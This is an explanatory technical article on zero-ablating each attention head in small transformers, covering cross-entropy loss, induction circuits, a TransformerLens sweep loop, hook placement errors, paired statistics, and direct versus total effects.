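# Zero-ablating every attention head in a small transformer: what the scores measure and how they differ from mean ablation

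## What does an attention head do, and what does it mean to ablate one?

Researchers ablate part of a neural network to find out what it contributes. They disable the part, run the network again and measure how much worse it performs. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the part is often an attention head, which carries information from earlier words in a text to the current one. A small transformer has few enough heads that researchers can ablate all of them, one at a time, and get a score for each. The simplest method replaces a head's output with zeros, which takes a few lines of code. Interpreting the scores is much harder and depends on what exactly a head computes.

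### Tokens, predictions and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into the model's predicted probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$.

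The loss scores that prediction. As Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the usual choice for language models is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 nats for a probability of 1 on the right token, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and 8.5 for a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Differences in nats correspond to ratios of probabilities. If the loss rises by 0.1, the geometric mean of the right token's probability falls by about 10%, and if the loss rises by 1, it falls to 37% of what it was.

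### The residual stream

As the model turns tokens into logits, it keeps one vector per position. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into logits.

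Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one component writes stays there unless a later component writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this. "Removing" a head is meaningful because its contribution is a separate term in the sum.

A standard transformer layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Many interpretability studies use attention-only models, which leave out the MLPs. Most models, including attention-only ones, also apply layer normalization, which rescales the vector each time a layer reads it. Most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except the division by the vector's spread, which depends on everything in the stream at that position.

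### How a head computes its output

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, as a row vector. The vector that one head adds at position $i$ is

$$a_i(x) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\,W_O$$

The matrix $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into a short value vector, and $W_O$ expands the result back to the full width of the stream. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, a value vector typically has 64 entries and the stream 768. (They use column vectors, so they write the product as $W_O W_V x_j$.) The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of the value at position $j$ goes into the output at position $i$. The sum covers only the current and earlier positions, so that the token being predicted cannot affect its own prediction.

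Two further matrices set the weights. The current position supplies a query, $x_i W_Q$, and every available position supplies a key, $x_j W_K$. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the length of those vectors, and applies a softmax over $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

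For instance, if three positions get scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. According to Elhage and colleagues, heads often attend to a default token when no better match exists, and the value vectors at those tokens tend to be small. A head that is idle on a given token therefore writes a small vector there, but not necessarily zero.

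The queries and keys determine where the head gets information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves and in what form. A researcher can study these two parts separately, or perturb one without changing the other.

Textbooks usually describe a layer of heads differently. They place the heads' short result vectors end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. The two descriptions are the same computation. Let $r^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,x_j W_V^h$ be the result of head $h$ at position $i$ before the output projection, and cut the large matrix into one block of rows per head:

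$$\begin{bmatrix} r^1 & r^2 & \cdots & r^H \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h W_O^h$$

Each block of the projection matrix multiplies only its own head's piece, so the layer's output is the sum of the separate head outputs. Zeroing a head's piece before the projection is therefore equivalent to deleting its term from the sum afterwards. The other heads in that layer are unaffected because they run in parallel on the same input. Every later component reads the altered residual stream and may respond to the change.

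### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The best-understood example of one head responding to another comes from attention-only models with two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" as an illustration. If each word is one token, a good guess for the next token is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time, and two heads work together to produce that guess.

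1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "sat" it attends to "cat", and it writes a vector into the stream at "sat" that amounts to "the token before this one was *cat*".
2. In the second layer, an induction head runs at the final "cat". Its query matches keys that carry the mark "the token before this one was *cat*". The position of "sat" has that mark, so most of the attention goes there.
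3. The induction head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ copy what they find. The head writes a vector that raises the logit of "sat".

The induction head can attend to the token *after* the earlier "cat" only because the previous-token head has already marked that position as following "cat". A single layer of ordinary heads can't do this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved, and without an earlier head the vector at "sat" contains no information about the word before it. To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They look for heads that attend from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, and that raise the probability of the token they attend to. Using random tokens rules out heads that rely only on which words tend to occur together.

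Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this textbook account in a comment published with the paper. His group found both kinds of head in its own two-layer models, replaced their attention scores with idealised versions, and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from ablating the same head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding a provision for two-token matches recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

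In a correction to their paper, Elhage and colleagues report that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism for induction. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head shifts those positions forward by one. So an induction head can work with an earlier head other than a previous-token head, at least in models that put position information into the residual stream.

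Heads that attend to a neighbouring token also appear in translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) call a head positional if, at least 90% of the time, its largest attention weight falls on the same neighbour, either the token before or the token after. When they pruned heads, the positional ones were among the last removed. A later review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), wrongly cites the study for the opposite result, that positional heads were among the least important.

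### Ablation and the ablation score

To ablate a head, a researcher runs the model up to the point where it has computed the head's output, swaps that output for something else, and lets the rest of the model run on the altered stream. The weights stay as they were, and there is no retraining. The methods differ in what goes in:

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with the zero vector.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference distribution, which is a chosen set of inputs.
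- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly drawn input.

Counterfactual ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a carefully matched prompt, and optimal ablation replaces it with a constant vector chosen to minimize the loss.

The ablation score of head $h$ is the change in loss on the same text:

$$\Delta_h = L_{\text{head } h \text{ ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

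A positive score means that ablation hurts the model's predictions, and a negative score means that the model predicts better without the head's normal output. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroes each head of a small transformer before, during and after an abrupt transition in training. Before the transition, every head scores below 0.02 nats. Midway through, head 3 of layer 0 (L0H3, counting from zero) scores 1.41 nats in one of the two task settings, which means that ablating it cuts the geometric mean probability of the right token to about a quarter of its normal value. A head's score therefore depends on the stage of training and the data used to measure it.

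The sign of an ablation score can mean different things in different studies. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) reports changes in accuracy and in BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Higher is better for both, so a negative change means that removing the head hurt performance.

The sweep comes from that paper, which zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model and in BERT, Google's model for filling in masked words, and found that most heads could be removed individually with little loss in performance. In the same year, Voita and colleagues pruned heads using learned on-off gates. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic then applied the method to small language models. Elhage and colleagues described heads as separate terms in a sum, and Olsson and colleagues zeroed each head in turn at many stages of training, performing more than 50,000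 ablations in total.

### The models that researchers test

The number of ablated runs in a sweep is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, which is small for the models discussed most often.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer attention-only model | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Four-layer model of *Marginals Before Conditionals* | 4 | 4 | 16 |
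| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | 1 to 6 | 12 | 12 to 72 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 |

The model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) is typical of the first kind. It has about 3 million parameters, a residual stream only 256 entries wide and a vocabulary cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 to keep the model small. It was trained for about 50,000 steps on a filtered portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It is a real but weak language model, with just enough layers for ordinary heads to form an induction circuit.

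Olsson and colleagues trained their small models both with and without MLPs, so the effect of adding MLPs can be studied in otherwise similar models. GPT-2 small, which has MLPs throughout, is the usual next step up because its weights are public and it writes passable English. Depth matters as well as head count. In the two-layer model, the output of a first-layer head passes through one more layer of heads before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, it passes through the MLP in its own layer and then eleven more layers, any of which may depend on that output.

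## How is every head zero-ablated in turn, and which details change the result?

A sweep requires a trained model, some text and a way to change the model's internal values while it runs. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the network's computation and can replace the values there. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose the texts and convert them to tokens once. Every run uses the same tokens.
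2. Run the intact model and record its loss.
3. Choose one head and run the model again, with a hook that replaces the head's output with zeros at every position.
4. Let the remaining layers run on the altered residual stream, and record the new loss.
5. Subtract the intact loss from the new loss. The result is the head's ablation score, Δ.
6. Remove the hook, so that the model is intact again.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for all $L \times H$ heads ($L$ layers with $H$ heads each).
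8. Plot the scores as a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head.

In TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda wrote for studying the internals of language models, the whole loop is short:

```python
intact = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
scores = torch.zeros(n_layers, n_heads)

for layer in range(n_layers):
    for head in range(n_heads):
        def zero_head(z, hook):
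            z[:, :, head, :] = 0      # text, position, head, entry
            return z
        ablated = model.run_with_hooks(
            tokens, return_type="loss",
            fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z", zero_head)])
        scores[layer, head] = ablated - intact
```

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* runs the same double loop over GPT-2 small, but replaces each head's output with that head's output on another prompt instead of with zeros. It plots the results on a colour scale centred on zero, which makes positive and negative scores easy to tell apart.

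TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs the loop for a single head. It zeroes L0H8 in GPT-2 small on one sentence of 33 tokens, and the loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453 nats. The ablation score is 1.454, so the geometric mean probability of the right token falls to 23% of its normal value. The notebook's text calls this head 7, but the code zeroes index 8. The code zeroes the head's value vectors instead of their weighted sum, which gives the same result because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The score is a poor estimate of how much the head matters in general because it comes from only 32 predictions in one sentence.

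Step 6 is easy to get wrong. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* warns that a hook attached by hand stays in place until the user removes it. The function in the code above removes its hooks after each run, but an error partway through can leave one behind. The next score then measures the effect of ablating two heads instead of one, and no error message appears. A quick check is to run the intact model again after the sweep and confirm that its loss hasn't changed.

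The sweep takes one pass over the data per head, plus one for the intact model, or 17 passes for a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and 145 for GPT-2 small. Ablating a head changes nothing in earlier layers, so a researcher who saves the residual stream at the start of each layer can begin each ablated run there, which cuts the work for GPT-2 small by nearly half. Even without this, the sweep is fast on short prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that an experiment with several sweeps of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a GPU. Computation becomes a concern when researchers repeat the sweep across training. Olsson and colleagues call it the most computationally intensive measurement in their study, although it splits into many small jobs that run on one GPU each.

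### Why both losses must come from the same text

Some texts are much harder to predict than others, and the difference is far larger than the effect of most heads. If the intact and ablated losses came from different texts, the difference in difficulty would swamp the score. On the same texts it cancels. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the loss from one example to the next, $\rho$ the correlation between the intact and ablated losses, and $n$ the number of independent examples. If both runs have the same $\sigma$, the variance of the score is

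$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With separate texts, $\rho$ is zero. The variance can fall to zero when the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example with two different models in which pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. An ablated model differs from the intact one by a single head, so the correlation is usually much higher.

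Suppose that $\sigma$ is 3 nats and there are 10,000 independent examples. The standard error is 0.042 nats with separate texts, and 0.0042 nats with the same texts and a correlation of 0.99. Scores below 0.02 nats, such as those in *Marginals Before Conditionals* before the transition, would be indistinguishable from noise with separate texts but might be measurable with the same texts.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, however. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups, and the same reasoning applies to tokens from one document. A simple method is to average the loss difference within each document and calculate the standard error across documents.

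### Where to zero the head

Many transformer implementations don't compute each head's output separately. They join the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by the output matrix. Zeroing a head's slice of that vector before the multiplication removes only that head, but zeroing a slice of the product does not.

In GPT-2 small, entries 0 to 63 of the long vector belong to head 0, entries 64 to 127 to head 1, and so on up to entry 767. After the multiplication, each entry $k$ is a sum over all the heads:

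$$\text{out}_k = \sum_{h} \sum_{m} r^h_m \,(W_O^h)_{mk}$$

Zeroing entries 64 to 127 at this point deletes what all twelve heads write to those 64 channels, but leaves head 1's contribution to the other 704 channels untouched.

Suppose a layer has two heads whose results are the single numbers 2 and 3, and the heads write in the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The layer's output is $2(1,1) + 3(1,-1) = (5, -1)$. Zeroing the first head's result before the projection leaves $(3, -3)$, as removing that head should. Zeroing the first channel after the projection gives $(0, -1)$, which isn't the output of either head.

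The mistake is easy to miss in GPT-2 because the vector has the same length before and after the projection, so the code runs without an error and returns a full grid of scores. Huang found the incorrect version in existing code during an audit and compared it with the correct one, using GPT-2 small and an artificial copying task. Each prompt lists four common English words, adds a full stop and repeats the first three words, so the right continuation is the fourth word. An induction head could solve this task.

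Across the 144 heads, the scores from the two placements had a correlation of only 0.057, or 0.110 when Huang compared ranks. The two placements had none of their five highest-scoring heads in common. Two random sets of five heads would be disjoint about 84% of the time, so the wrong placement did no better than chance at finding the top heads. The two scores for a head differed by 0.067 nats on average, more than twice the average effect of a head on this task (about 0.029 nats). The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers and 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no head in common.

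TransformerLens avoids the problem by giving each head its own index at `hook_z`, just before the output projection. In the standard Hugging Face version of GPT-2, the hook must act on the *input* of the output projection, but the faulty code acted on the output of the whole attention block. Huang's code includes tests that check that the hook zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. GPT-2's projection also adds a bias vector for the whole layer, which remains when a slice is zeroed before the projection.

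Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also replace the head's short vector before the projection. Their method searches for the best constant to put in its place, and a search over the full width of the residual stream could choose a constant with components in directions the head cannot produce. They note that for the other ablation methods, replacing the short vector gives the same result as replacing the full-width output.

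### Why accuracy can hide an effect

Some researchers record accuracy instead of loss, as Michel and colleagues did with BERT. Accuracy changes only when the model's top prediction changes, so it can miss large changes in probability. Huang tested GPT-2 small on the copying task and on additions such as "Q: 7+5=", using 200 prompts for each. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the additions.

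Accuracy on the additions is already at its minimum, so a sweep scored by accuracy would show no harm from ablating any of the 144 heads. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall from its average of -7.44 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%.

Accuracy on the copying task is close to its ceiling, and a head can contribute a lot to the prediction without affecting it. The right word's average log-probability is -0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five heads that Huang selected lowers the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces the probability to about 29%. The right word may still be more probable than any other word, in which case accuracy would not change even though the ablation removed a third of the right word's probability.

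Huang therefore scored heads by the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, which equals the rise in loss for a one-token answer. The ceiling problem depends on the model as well as the task. DistilGPT2 got 90.0% of the copying prompts right, so accuracy could show damage more easily, but it got none of the additions right.

### Held-out data and matched controls

The highest of the 144 scores is likely to be an overestimate, because a head can rank first partly by luck on the chosen prompts. To guard against this, Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before computing any scores, then used the discovery half only to pick the five highest-scoring heads and the held-out half only to measure them. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

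The selected heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Their average score on the held-out prompts was 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Whether that is a large effect depends on what other heads score, so Huang compared it with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times:

- The random controls are sets of five heads from anywhere in the model. They averaged 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% of draws fell between -0.033 and 0.113.
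- The layer-matched controls have as many heads from each layer as the selected set, but exclude the selected heads themselves. They averaged 0.051 nats, and the middle 90% fell between 0.001 and 0.098.

Layer matching matters because three of the five heads are in layer 0. If ablating any head in that layer did a lot of damage, the selected heads would score higher than heads drawn at random from all layers, even if they were typical of their own layer. They scored about eight times as high as their layer-matched controls, so layer alone doesn't explain the result. The controls need no extra runs because each draw averages scores already computed in the sweep.

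None of the 1,000 draws in either control reached 0.412, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with that many draws. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because every layer-matched control consists of heads that ranked below the selected ones on the discovery half, and the ranking barely changed on the held-out half. The selected heads were therefore almost certain to have a larger effect than those controls, so the size of the gap is more informative than the p-value. The held-out prompts use the same template and pool of words as the discovery prompts, so testing on them guards against luck in the sample but can't show that the ranking holds for other kinds of copying.

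A head can matter for copying because it matters for every task. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's score on the additions from its score on the copying task. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). The selected heads still scored about 0.27 nats on the additions, two thirds of their score on copying. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The selected heads again scored higher than both controls on copying, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

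In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads scored 0.586 nats on held-out copying prompts, compared with 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. The difference between tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The heads found in DistilGPT2 therefore seem to matter more for copying than for addition, while the evidence for GPT-2 small is weak. Addition is an awkward comparison because neither model can add. A head's score on that task probably reflects whatever makes the model predict a number, not any arithmetic.

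Huang doesn't claim that the five heads in GPT-2 small carry out induction, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* identifies L5H5 and L6H9 as induction heads in the same model, and neither is in the top five. Huang used zero ablation, which gives later layers an input unlike those in training, so part of the 0.412 nats may come from that disruption rather than from the loss of what the heads compute. Huang describes mean or resample ablation as a natural check but didn't run either.

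### Task prompts or general text

Heads can rank differently depending on whether the sweep uses ordinary text, which measures each head's contribution to prediction in general, or task prompts, which measure its contribution to one ability. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroes heads in the 16-head first layer of a small transformer and records both accuracy on a specific task and loss on general text.

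| Heads zeroed | Task accuracy | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four of these | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

L0H15 matters most for the task, but on general text the most important head is L0H6. The contrast is clearer for groups of heads. Zeroing the four candidates nearly destroys the model's ability to do the task, while zeroing four other heads leaves it intact. On general text, zeroing either group raises the loss by a similar amount, 0.117 nats for the candidates and 0.096 for the others, so general text alone would give a researcher little reason to single out the candidates. The task is a small part of what the model does, so even a large effect on it nearly disappears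 in the average loss.

With task prompts, a researcher can also measure something narrower than loss. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary", and records the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On its eight prompts, GPT-2 small has an average difference of 3.552, so the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Each sentence appears in two versions with opposite answers, so averaging over them cancels any general preference for one name.

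A head that raises the logits of both names equally lowers the loss but has no direct effect on the logit difference. The logit difference therefore isolates the choice between the names and leaves out recognising that a name should come next. Which measure is better depends on whether the experiment is meant to study that recognition too.

### True tokens or the intact model's predictions

The usual ablation score compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. If $p$ is the intact model's distribution over the next token and $p_h$ is the distribution with head $h$ ablated, their score is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

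$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_h) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p_{h,k}}$$

This score is never negative and is zero only if the predictions stay the same, whereas the usual score can be zero or negative even when the predictions change a lot. For example, if two tokens are equally likely to come next and ablating a head changes the model's probabilities for them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the average loss on the true tokens stays the same. The usual score is then 0, but the divergence is 0.081 nats.

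The usual score and the divergence both average $\log(p_k / p_{h,k})$ over possible next tokens, but the usual score weights each token by its true probability, while the divergence uses the intact model's probability. The two would be equal if the intact model predicted the true distribution exactly. GPT-2 is far from doing so, since larger models have a loss more than 1 nat lower, as Li and Janson note.

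They prefer the divergence partly because it needs less data. A text shows only one next token at each position, while the intact model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They also point out that some components may make a model slightly worse on one kind of text in exchange for making it better on others. Removing these components can lower the loss on the first kind of text, which gives them a negative score even though they are part of how the model works. Loss on the true tokens is better for finding the heads that help the model predict text, and the divergence is better for finding the heads that shape its predictions.

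### Whether to ablate the first position

The code at the start of this section zeroes a head at every position, including the first. Many researchers put a beginning-of-text token there, and TransformerLens adds one by default. Heads often attend to the first position when no other position is relevant.

Li and Janson don't zero a head's output at the first position. That position can't receive information from later tokens, so if every text starts with the same special token, the head's output there is always the same and carries no information about the text. But later heads may depend on the first position as a place to put attention they don't need elsewhere. Zeroing an early head there changes the keys and values that later heads read, which can disrupt them on every text. The ablation score then includes this disruption as well as the loss of the head's contribution at other positions.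 Heads in the last layer don't have this problem, because no later head reads their output.

The first position still attracts unusually strong attention when the special token is left out. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moves the token to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, a much larger model. The study's measure of how strongly attention concentrates on the first position falls only from 0.932 to 0.918, even though an ordinary token is now there. Leaving out the special token also puts a real word in the first position, so a head's output there varies from text to text, and the argument for leaving that output unablated no longer applies.

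The special token can also affect how well the model performs before any ablation. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to expect one at the start of every text, but the *Main Demo Notebook* gives an example in which it helps. On a sentence that begins with the name "Claire", the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 6.754 with the token and 2.782 without it. Part of that gap may arise because "Claire" splits into two tokens when no space comes before it. The notebook suggests that the first position matters much more in experiments on short prompts than on the texts of more than 1,000 tokens that models see in training.

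## What part of a head's work does its score measure?

When a sweep zeroes a head, the rest of the model still runs and reacts to the missing vector. The ablation score therefore measures the head's total effect, which combines its own contribution to the prediction with every change that its absence causes in later components. A head's output can affect the prediction by four routes:

- The unembedding reads it from the final residual stream and turns it into logits.
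- Later heads use it in their queries and keys, so it affects where they attend.
- Later heads use it in their values, so it affects what information they move.
- MLPs read it as part of their input, so it affects what they write.

These routes can combine, for instance when an MLP's altered output changes a later head's queries. The direct effect is the head's contribution through the unembedding alone, with every later component's output held fixed.

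### Separating the direct effect from the rest

Let $a$ be the head's output, $s$ everything else in the residual stream just after the head's attention layer, and $R(\cdot)$ the sum of what all later components add, which depends on the stream they read. Each symbol covers every position in the text, because later heads can carry the head's output from one position to another. Leaving out the final layer normalization, the intact model's logits are $(s + a + R(s+a))\,W_U$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. With the head zeroed, they are $(s + R(s))\,W_U$. Ablation therefore removes

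$$\underbrace{a\,W_U}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[R(s+a) - R(s)\big]\,W_U}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) gives a shorter version of this split that counts everything the later components write as the indirect effect. That includes what they would have written without the head. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes this part.

A researcher can measure a head's direct effect on the logits without an ablation, by saving the head's output during one intact run and multiplying it by $W_U$. To get the direct effect in nats, they can subtract that output from the saved final residual stream and recalculate the loss without rerunning any later component. The final layer normalization complicates this, because removing a head changes the spread that the normalization divides by. Keeping the divisor from the intact run fixes this and lets the logits remain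 a sum of separate contributions.

The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect when measured in logits. They may not when each is measured separately as a change in loss, in nats, because the softmax is nonlinear.

A head with a weak direct effect can still contribute to the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues use a copying score, ranging from -1 to 1, that measures how much a head's output, passed straight to the unembedding, raises the logit of the token the head attends to. In a 40-layer model, a head that copies text literally scores 0.89, while a head that matches words across English, French and German scores 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process the translation head's output further before it affects the prediction.

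### A worked example with an induction pair

Some invented numbers show how much the total and direct effects can differ. Suppose a two-layer model has one previous-token head and one induction head, and the current token has appeared before. The induction head can attend to 21 earlier positions, each with a different token. Using the information written by the previous-token head, it gives the right position an attention score of 6 and the other 20 a score of 0. The softmax then puts $e^6/(e^6+20) = 0.95$ of the attention on the right token.

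The induction head adds 8 times the attention weight to the logit of each token it attends to. The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and nothing else contributes to the logits. The correct token gets a logit of about 7.6 and a probability of 97.6%, so the loss is 0.02 nats.

Without the previous-token head's mark, the induction head attends equally to all 21 positions, giving each 1/21 of its attention, or about 0.05. The right token's logit falls to 0.38, the same as for the 20 wrong tokens in the sequence, and its probability falls to 2.5%. That is slightly higher than the 2% it gets when the induction head is zeroed and all 50 logits are equal, because the induction head still raises the logits of tokens that have already appeared.

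| Heads zeroed | Loss (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Previous-token head | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| Induction head | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| Both | 3.91 | 3.89 |

The two heads have nearly the same ablation score but very different direct effects. The previous-token head writes nothing that the unembedding reads, so its direct effect is zero and its whole score comes from its effect on the induction head's keys. The induction head is in the last layer of an attention-only model, so ablating it doesn't change any other head's output, and its total effect equals its direct effect.

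The scores add up to about 7.6 nats, although the two heads together lower the loss by only 3.9. Both heads are necessary for the same predictions, so adding their scores counts most of the benefit twice. Nothing in how the model works supports crediting each head with about half the benefit, as converting the scores to percentages would do. Removing the previous-token head first raises the loss by 3.69 nats, and then removing the induction head raises it by only another 0.20. In the opposite order, the increases are 3.89 and 0. Scores can also add up to less than the heads' joint benefit when two heads do the same job and either can do it alone.

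For these reasons, a sweep can't divide a model's performance among its heads. Each score measures only how much worse the model does when that head alone is removed.

### Ablating a head while attention patterns stay fixed

A researcher who wants to exclude a head's influence on where later heads attend can use pattern-preserving ablation. Olsson and colleagues describe it in two steps:

1. Run the intact model and save the attention weights of every head.
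2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the saved weights.

They call the ordinary version, in which later heads recalculate their attention, full ablation. The two kinds of ablation and the direct effect include different routes:

| Route to the prediction | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
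| Values of later heads | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLPs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Queries and keys of later heads | Yes | No | No |

In the worked example, pattern-preserving ablation gives the previous-token head a score of 0, down from 3.69. The induction head still puts 0.95 of its attention on the right token, even though the information it needs to find that token is gone. The induction head's own score remains 3.89. Both results for the previous-token head are correct, because the model needs that head, but only to direct the induction head's attention.

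Pattern-preserving ablation keeps the attention weights fixed, so in an attention-only model each head acts as a linear function of the residual stream. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalization, the logits are then a sum of terms, each following one path from a token's embedding to the unembedding, through some sequence of heads or none. Zeroing a head removes exactly the terms whose paths go through it. This isn't true in a model with MLPs, because an MLP's response to a head's output depends on what else is in the stream.

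### Measuring paths instead of heads

Elhage and colleagues fixed attention patterns in the same way to measure whole classes of paths at once. A two-layer attention-only model with $H$ heads per layer has one path that goes through no head, $2H$ paths through one head and $H^2$ paths through two. On a two-head path, a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head with its own attention pattern.

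They had already compared the heads' weight matrices and found no sign that second-layer values drew much on first-layer outputs. But many small contributions could still add up, so they checked with an ablation. An ordinary ablation can't isolate these paths because no single vector in the model holds their contribution. Their procedure runs the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
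2. Run it with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Every head now sees only the token embeddings, and so does the unembedding. The loss, $L_0$, reflects only the path through no head.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. The loss, $L_1$, includes paths through at most one head.
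4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The loss, $L_2$, includes paths through at most two heads, which in a two-layer model is all of them.

$L_0 - L_1$ is the improvement from one-head paths, and $L_1 - L_2$ is the further improvement from two-head paths. Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head paths had a "pretty small marginal effect" in their model. One-head paths through the second layer mattered more than those through the first, so they recommend focusing on second-layer heads when studying how the model produces its logits. They expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of head combinations grows quickly with depth.

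The first layer may still be important despite this result. The method uses attention patterns from the intact run, so a second-layer induction head already attends to the right place when its contribution is counted. The method therefore counts the previous-token head's help as part of the induction head's contribution, just as pattern-preserving ablation does in the worked example. Elhage and colleagues note that their test measures only what passes through values, and that a variant of the procedure could isolate the effects of queries or keys.

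### What ablations across training showed

The largest published set of head ablations in small models comes from Olsson and colleagues. They studied 34 models but ablated heads only in the small ones, not in their full-scale models of up to 13 billion parameters. A series of six small models, one of each depth from one to six layers, has 252 heads in total. Ablating each head at 200 points in training would take 50,400 ablations, and each ablation uses 10,000 text examples.

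Olsson and colleagues did not sweep the larger models because doing so would have taken too much compute. They estimate that the compute needed for a full sweep grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because larger models have more heads and each run takes longer. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need about 10,000 times as much compute.

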